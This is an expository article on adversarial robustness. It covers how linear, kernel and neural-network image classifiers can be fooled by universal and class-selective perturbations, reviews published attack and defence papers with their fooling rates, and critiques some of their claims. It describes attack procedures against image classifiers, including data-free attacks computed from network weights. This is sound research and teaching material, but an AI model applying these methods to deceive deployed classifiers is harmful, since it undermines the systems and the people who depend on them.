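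A machine that withstands attacks on its training examples may still fail when new examples are attacked. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* bounds this gap for linear machines with K classes. If training limits the ℓ2 norm of each weight vector, ℓ∞ attacks of size ε add a term to the bound proportional to εK^(3/2)√(d/n), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input features. For 784-pixel images, √d is 28. Limiting the ℓ1 norm instead removes the factor √d. Because this is an upper bound, it does not prove that robust training needs more data when there are more classes. For two classes, however, the paper shows that the corresponding dependence of Rademacher complexity on d is unavoidable.

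Shen and colleagues tested worst-case training on three two-class tasks, applying the perturbations to a neural network's last-layer features. In each task, they changed one rare group's test images or comments. For instance, the men with blond hair wore glasses in the test photographs but not in the training photographs. The table compares training without perturbations (ε = 0) and training that learned a separate ε for each group.

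| Task | Worst group, ε = 0 | Worst group, learned ε | Average, ε = 0 | Average, learned ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 73.9% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 76.9% |
| Hair colour | 77.0% | 82.8% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Toxic comments | 57.9% | 57.4% | 79.1% | 78.5% |

Only the hair-colour task shows a sizeable gain, and that gain is uncertain because the standard deviations over three runs were 4.3 and 3.1 percentage points. Average accuracy fell in only one task, by 0.6 points. The experiments used the logistic loss and test data with natural rather than adversarial changes, so they do not measure how much the worst-case Crammer–Singer loss improves robustness to an attacker, or how much accuracy it loses on unperturbed inputs.

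In the abstract of the 2026 version of their study, Su and colleagues claim that their perturbations can help "efficiently improve the robustness of the training model". They don't make this claim in the abstract of the 2022 preprint, and the newer abstract includes neither a method nor figures. One possible method is to add perturbed images to the training set. For a universal perturbation r, this would protect mainly against that r, and an attacker could compute a new one for the retrained machine. For perturbations of single inputs, the worst-case loss already covers every perturbation of size ε, so a linear machine does not need the extra images.

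## Do these results hold for kernel machines and neural networks?

Kernel machines and most neural-network classifiers score their classes as a linear machine does, but they transform the input first. If φ(x) stands for the transformed input (its features), class k's score is

s_k = w_k·φ(x) + b_k,

and the highest score decides the label. In a neural network, φ is everything before the last layer. In a kernel machine, the kernel value of two inputs equals the dot product of their features, so the machine never has to compute φ itself.

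The linear results therefore hold for an attacker who can add a vector to the features. If the attacker adds the same vector to every input's features, inputs already assigned to the class whose score rises most keep their label, so the attack can fool inputs from at most K − 1 classes. But attackers usually change the input x rather than its features φ(x). Adding r to x changes the features by φ(x + r) − φ(x), which depends on x, so the class whose score rises most can differ from one input to the next.

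### One shift that fools every class

A single vector can fool only one class of a two-class linear machine, but it can fool both classes of some nonlinear machines. For example, suppose a machine labels a number x by the sign of sin x. Because sin(x + π) = −sin x, adding π changes the label of every input not exactly on a boundary, so the fooling rate is 100%.

A support vector machine can learn this rule. The kernel cos(x − z) has the features (cos x, sin x). Training with C ≥ ½ on one positive example at π/2 and one negative example at −π/2 gives w = (0, 1) and b = 0, so the score is sin x. Adding π to an input moves its features to the opposite point on the unit circle. No fixed shift of the features could do the same, because the features of positive inputs move down while those of negative inputs move up.

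The construction extends to K classes with the scores

s_k = cos(x − 2πk/K).

Adding 2π/K to the input gives each class the score that the previous class had. Label k becomes k + 1, and label K becomes 1. This single vector therefore relabels all K classes in a cycle, which no vector can do in a linear machine.

These shifts are large, however. In the sine machine, every input is within π/2 of a boundary, so a shift of π is at least twice the distance required to reach one. The example proves that a perturbation can exceed the K − 1 limit, but not that a small one can.

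### Kernel machines under attack

If the scores are continuous, an input keeps its label until another class's score equals that of its current class. The robust radius is therefore still the smallest of K − 1 distances, one for each other class, but these distances no longer have a simple formula.

Su and Li (2022), in *An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines*, compute the distance numerically for two classes. The machine's score is

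f(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ · kernel(x, xᵢ) + b,

where training determines the λᵢ. For an input with a positive score, they minimise the squared length of r subject to f(x + r) ≤ −ε, with a tiny ε to push the input just over the boundary. The solution satisfies

2r + μ∇f(x + r) = 0, f(x + r) = −ε, μ > 0.

The first equation requires r to point opposite to the gradient of the score at the perturbed input. In a linear machine that gradient is w everywhere, which gives the explicit formula. With a Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ||x − z||₂²), the gradient depends on r through a sum of exponentials, and we cannot isolate r. Su and Li use a standard MATLAB solver for the d + 1 equations.

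Su and Li prove that a suitable perturbation exists for a small enough ε, because the attacker can always move x onto a correctly labelled training example of the other class. But the equations can have several solutions. In the sine machine with x = 1 and ε close to zero, r = −1, r = 2.14 and r = 8.42 all satisfy them, and r = −1 is the shortest. Su and Li acknowledge that the problem may be nonconvex, yet they conclude that their perturbation is the smallest compared with other methods, which the equations do not guarantee.

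On 366 images of handwritten zeros and ones, the method reached a fooling rate of 100% with linear, Gaussian and polynomial kernels once ε was large enough. It did the same on 4,038 photographs of dogs and trucks with a Gaussian kernel. Each perturbation is fitted to its own image and has no size limit, so these rates show that the solver works but don't measure how fragile the machines are.

When Su and Li also raised γ from 0.00001 to 0.09, the perturbations took on more of the shape of the digit under attack. A very small γ makes a Gaussian machine almost linear, because the kernel is then close to 1 − γ||x − xᵢ||₂² and the terms in ||x||₂² cancel, since training makes the sum of λᵢyᵢ zero. The perturbation direction is then nearly the same for every image. A larger γ lets it depend more on the individual image.

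The linear distance formula still gives a guarantee for kernel machines. Let L be the lead over a rival and D the length of the difference between the two weight vectors in feature space, which one can compute from kernel values. To close the lead, the features must move by at least L/D. With a Gaussian kernel, a perturbation r moves them by exactly √(2 − 2exp(−γ||r||₂²)), and hence

||r||₂² ≥ −ln(1 − L²/(2D²)) / γ.

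For γ = 0.01 and L/D = 0.5, no perturbation shorter than 3.65 can reduce the lead to zero. If L/D is √2 or more, no perturbation of any length can. The true distance is usually larger than this bound, because the nearest boundary point in feature space usually does not correspond to any input.

A very large perturbation also behaves differently with a Gaussian kernel. It moves every input so far from the training examples that all kernel values vanish, leaving only the numbers b_k. All the inputs then get the label with the largest b_k, whichever direction the attacker chose.

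### One pattern for most photographs

The attack in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, the 2016 paper on neural networks, builds its vector v step by step. It starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images. If adding v changes an image's label, the attack moves on to the next image. Otherwise it uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would relabel the image, adds that change to v, and shrinks v if it exceeds the size limit. It repeats this until v fools enough of the images.

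The researchers built each vector from 10,000 ImageNet training photographs and let it change each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The vectors fooled six networks on 77.8% to 93.7% of new photographs. Even a vector built from only 500 photographs, one for every two classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new ones. A vector built for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks at least 53% of the time.

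None of these rates exceeds 99.9%, the ceiling for a linear machine with 1,000 balanced classes. For GoogLeNet, the classes fell into separate groups, and most classes in a group shared one dominant label, which the attacker had not chosen. A linear machine can also have several dominant labels under a moderate perturbation if a few classes gain most from it.

In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found something close to a favoured class in a network that sorts CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. One universal perturbation lowered the accuracy for every class except "bird". In a similar network for 100 classes, many classes kept a high accuracy. This does not rule out a favoured class, because a perturbation of limited size may be too weak to move images from the other classes into it.

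The dominant labels may occupy large regions, as the 2016 paper suggested, or the perturbation may imitate an object. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) computed perturbations that push all images towards one chosen class. When amplified, these contained recognisable birds, cat heads and outlines of cars. They also cut 64 random patches out of a perturbation and tested each one alone. The patches that worked best were also the easiest to recognise.

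When Park and colleagues shifted a perturbation made for a single image by more than eight pixels, its success rate fell to 10%, the level of chance with ten classes. Universal perturbations kept some of their effect when shifted. This is consistent with the network responding to a universal perturbation as it would to an object in the picture. Park and colleagues chose the target classes, so their experiments support this account of dominant labels only indirectly.

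### Flat or curved boundaries?

A universal perturbation needs a direction that brings many inputs closer to a boundary at once. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, first assume that the boundary near each input is flat. Suppose that every input has a robust radius of 1 and that all the boundary normals lie in a space of m dimensions. They prove that some vector v of length at most

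√(e·m) / δ

works in one direction or the other: for a share of at least 1 − δ of the inputs, adding v or subtracting it changes the label.

In a linear machine, the normals are the differences w_i − w_j, which span at most K − 1 dimensions. With ten classes and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 49. If the normals spanned all 784 dimensions of a digit image, it would be about 462. But a universal perturbation must use the same sign for every input. For at least 90% of inputs, either v or −v changes the label, so the better of the two is guaranteed to relabel only 45% of inputs.

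The boundary normals of neural networks also cluster. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* reports that a random vector drawn from the 100 main normal directions of CaffeNet fooled the network on nearly 38% of images, compared with 10% for an ordinary random vector of the same length. According to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, however, the normals of such networks typically span more dimensions than there are classes, so the flat model's bound is too large to explain how small the successful perturbations are.

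In the second model, the boundary can curve around the input. Suppose a class's region is a disc of radius 5 and an input lies 1 unit from the edge. If the attacker moves the input at right angles to the shortest way out, in either direction, it leaves the disc after √(5² − 4²) = 3 units. The same movement would never cross a flat boundary 1 unit away. If the boundaries near most inputs curve along the same direction, one short vector in that direction can relabel most of them, and so can its opposite.

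Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on LeNet, a small network, using CIFAR-10 photographs. They measured the boundary's curvature near 100 training images, averaged the results, and kept the directions in which the boundary curved most. Random vectors from the space spanned by these directions fooled nearly 85% of new images. The 2016 attack did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. Vectors from the space of boundary normals fooled fewer images, which supports curvature over the flat model, at least for this network. The 85% rate is still below the 90% maximum for a balanced ten-class linear machine.

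Gupta and colleagues describe the boundaries of neural networks as largely linear. This is compatible with the findings of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who also found the boundary nearly flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few. For a network that reads handwritten digits, Gupta and colleagues found points where two classes tie by moving along the line between an image and its adversarial version. They then fitted a hyperplane to the points for each pair of classes. In 38 of the 81 cases the fit was close, with a coefficient of determination of at least 0.9.

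After adversarial training, none of the 81 boundaries was close to flat. One random vector from the five main directions of the single-image perturbations fooled 36% of images before this training and only 1.7% after it. Curvature alone therefore does not make a network vulnerable to universal perturbations. The theory of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also requires the boundaries near different inputs to curve along shared directions, and in the retrained network the perturbations for different images had much less in common.

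### Choosing which classes to fool

An attacker may want to fool only some classes, so that the attack attracts less attention. In a linear machine, this is possible if the K − 1 differences between one weight vector and the others are linearly independent. The attacker can then choose a perturbation that adds the same amount to the score of every spared class and a smaller amount to the score of every chosen class. Inputs assigned to the spared classes keep their labels, and a large enough multiple of the perturbation moves every input of a finite data set out of the chosen classes.

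In the three-class machine with w₁ = (1, 1), w₂ = (3, 0) and w₃ = (−4, −1), the direction (1, −7) does this for class 1. It raises the scores of classes 2 and 3 by 3 each and lowers the score of class 1 by 6.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, pursued the same goal for neural networks. They argue that such a perturbation must have some influence on the spared classes because it adds noise to their images. The linear example shows that this noise need not change any labels in the spared classes, but in the networks it changed some. The perturbation is trained to reduce the correct class's lead on images from the chosen classes while preserving the labels of images from the spared classes. Each training step uses equal numbers of images from the chosen and spared classes.

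A perturbation aimed at three aircraft classes, limited to 15 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, reduced the accuracy of the network ResNet-152 on those classes from 86.0% to 7.3%. Accuracy on the other classes fell from 78.3% to 62.2%. Selectivity varied widely. An attack on space objects was hardly selective on VGG-16, where it lowered accuracy by 20.0 percentage points on the chosen classes and 18.5 on the others.

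Limiting the damage to the spared classes required training on their images, because otherwise nothing in the training keeps their scores in balance. In a test with 100 classes, Zhang and colleagues first trained a perturbation only on images from five chosen classes. It lowered accuracy by 63.2 points on those classes and by 53.7 points on the other 95. When they trained on images from both groups, the drops were 48.8 and 17.3 points.

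A harder attack would use one vector r to give many images different chosen labels. With a linear machine, r cannot even swap two labels, moving one image from A to B and another from B to A. Such a swap may be possible with a neural network, because the network behaves like a different linear machine near each image. Giving one image a chosen label imposes K − 1 linear conditions on r, so n images impose n(K − 1). CIFAR-10 has 10 labels and 3,072 adjustable numbers per image, enough to satisfy the conditions for 341 images if the conditions are all independent. The solution may be so large that the linear approximations no longer hold, so this count shows only that the restriction on linear machines does not carry over to neural networks.

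### Training against universal perturbations

Adding a fixed set of universal perturbations to the training images helps little. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* describes a test in which the researchers computed ten of them for the network VGG-F and continued its training on a mix of clean and perturbed images. A newly computed perturbation then fooled the network on 76.2% of images, compared with 93.7% before. Repeating the procedure left the rate at 80.0%.

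Updating the perturbation throughout training works much better. Benz and colleagues compared several versions on CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. Their own method keeps a separate perturbation for each class.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under a universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 20.9% |
| Against perturbations of single images | 83.8% | 82.6% |
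| Against one universal perturbation | 93.7% | 88.5% |
| Against one perturbation per class | 93.6% | 93.0% |

Training with one perturbation per class nearly removes the effect of the attack and lowers ordinary accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. Training against perturbations of single images lowers it by 11.1 points, but this addresses a harder problem, because an attacker who can fit the perturbation to each image has far more freedom. The table does not show how well the last two networks would withstand such an attacker.

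### Attacks computed from the weights alone

If a network were linear, an attacker could compute a perturbation from its weights without seeing any images. To try this, Gupta and colleagues treated the network as linear by removing the nonlinear functions between its layers and replacing each step that takes a maximum with one that takes an average. This left a single linear machine with one weight vector for each class. They then applied their linear formula for class-universal perturbations, which targets the average rival.

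The attack fooled five ImageNet networks on 34–52% of images, while random perturbations fooled them on 8–10%. The next table compares this attack with two others that use a linear approximation of the network around each image. The limit on perturbation size differs between data sets but is the same for every row.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (VGG-16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation at each image, nearest rival | 97.5% | 97.5% | 99.4% |
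| Approximation at each image, average rival | 81.5% | 83.9% | 96.2% |
| One linear machine for all images, average rival | 87.5% | 51.8% | 46.0% |

Linear approximations guide the attack very accurately when the attacker can make a new one for each image. Using the same one for every image lowered the fooling rate by 50 percentage points on VGG-16 but did not lower it on the digits. The VGG-16 results also varied widely by class, with the attack fooling less than 20% of the images in 77 classes and more than 80% in 37 others. The same classes tended to be vulnerable in a second network, where a class's fooling rate differed from its VGG-16 rate by 11 points on average.

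*Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models* (Yan and Tian, 2025) describes an attack that uses the weights of each linear layer separately and needs no photographs. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, which stretches one direction most. The attack looks for a perturbation that lines up with this direction at each layer in turn, ignoring the nonlinear functions in between.

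Yan and Tian justify the attack with a theorem about networks whose nonlinear functions never increase the distance between two inputs. Such a network can magnify a perturbation by at most the product of the largest factors by which its linear layers can each stretch an input. They conclude that the network's vulnerability comes mainly from its linear layers.

The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it does not establish this. A network that multiplies x by 1,000, replaces negative results with zero, changes the sign, and again replaces negative results with zero always outputs zero, so no perturbation has any effect even though the product of its stretches is 1,000. Conversely, the sine function in the sine machine never increases distances, yet adding it allows one vector to fool both classes instead of only one.

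The experimental evidence is stronger. The table gives fooling rates for perturbations with a limit of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. The 2016 attack used CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet, rather than AlexNet itself.

| Network | 2016 attack, using 10,000 images | Yan and Tian, all linear layers | Yan and Tian, first half of the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 93.3% | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 93.4% | 67.1% |
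| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 92.3% | 78.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 60.4% | 56.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 65.5% | – |

The attack works best on AlexNet and the VGG networks, whose layers form a single chain, as the theorem assumes. It does much worse on GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, which contain parallel branches or connections that skip layers. Newer attacks that use training images are stronger, and the best one in the comparison by Yan and Tian fooled the same five networks on 92–98% of images.

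Their abstract says that an attacker who knows only half the linear layers loses just 4% in success rate. That is true of AlexNet, but the rate for VGG-16 fell by 26 percentage points. All five networks date from 2016 or earlier, so the results may not carry over to newer kinds of image classifier.
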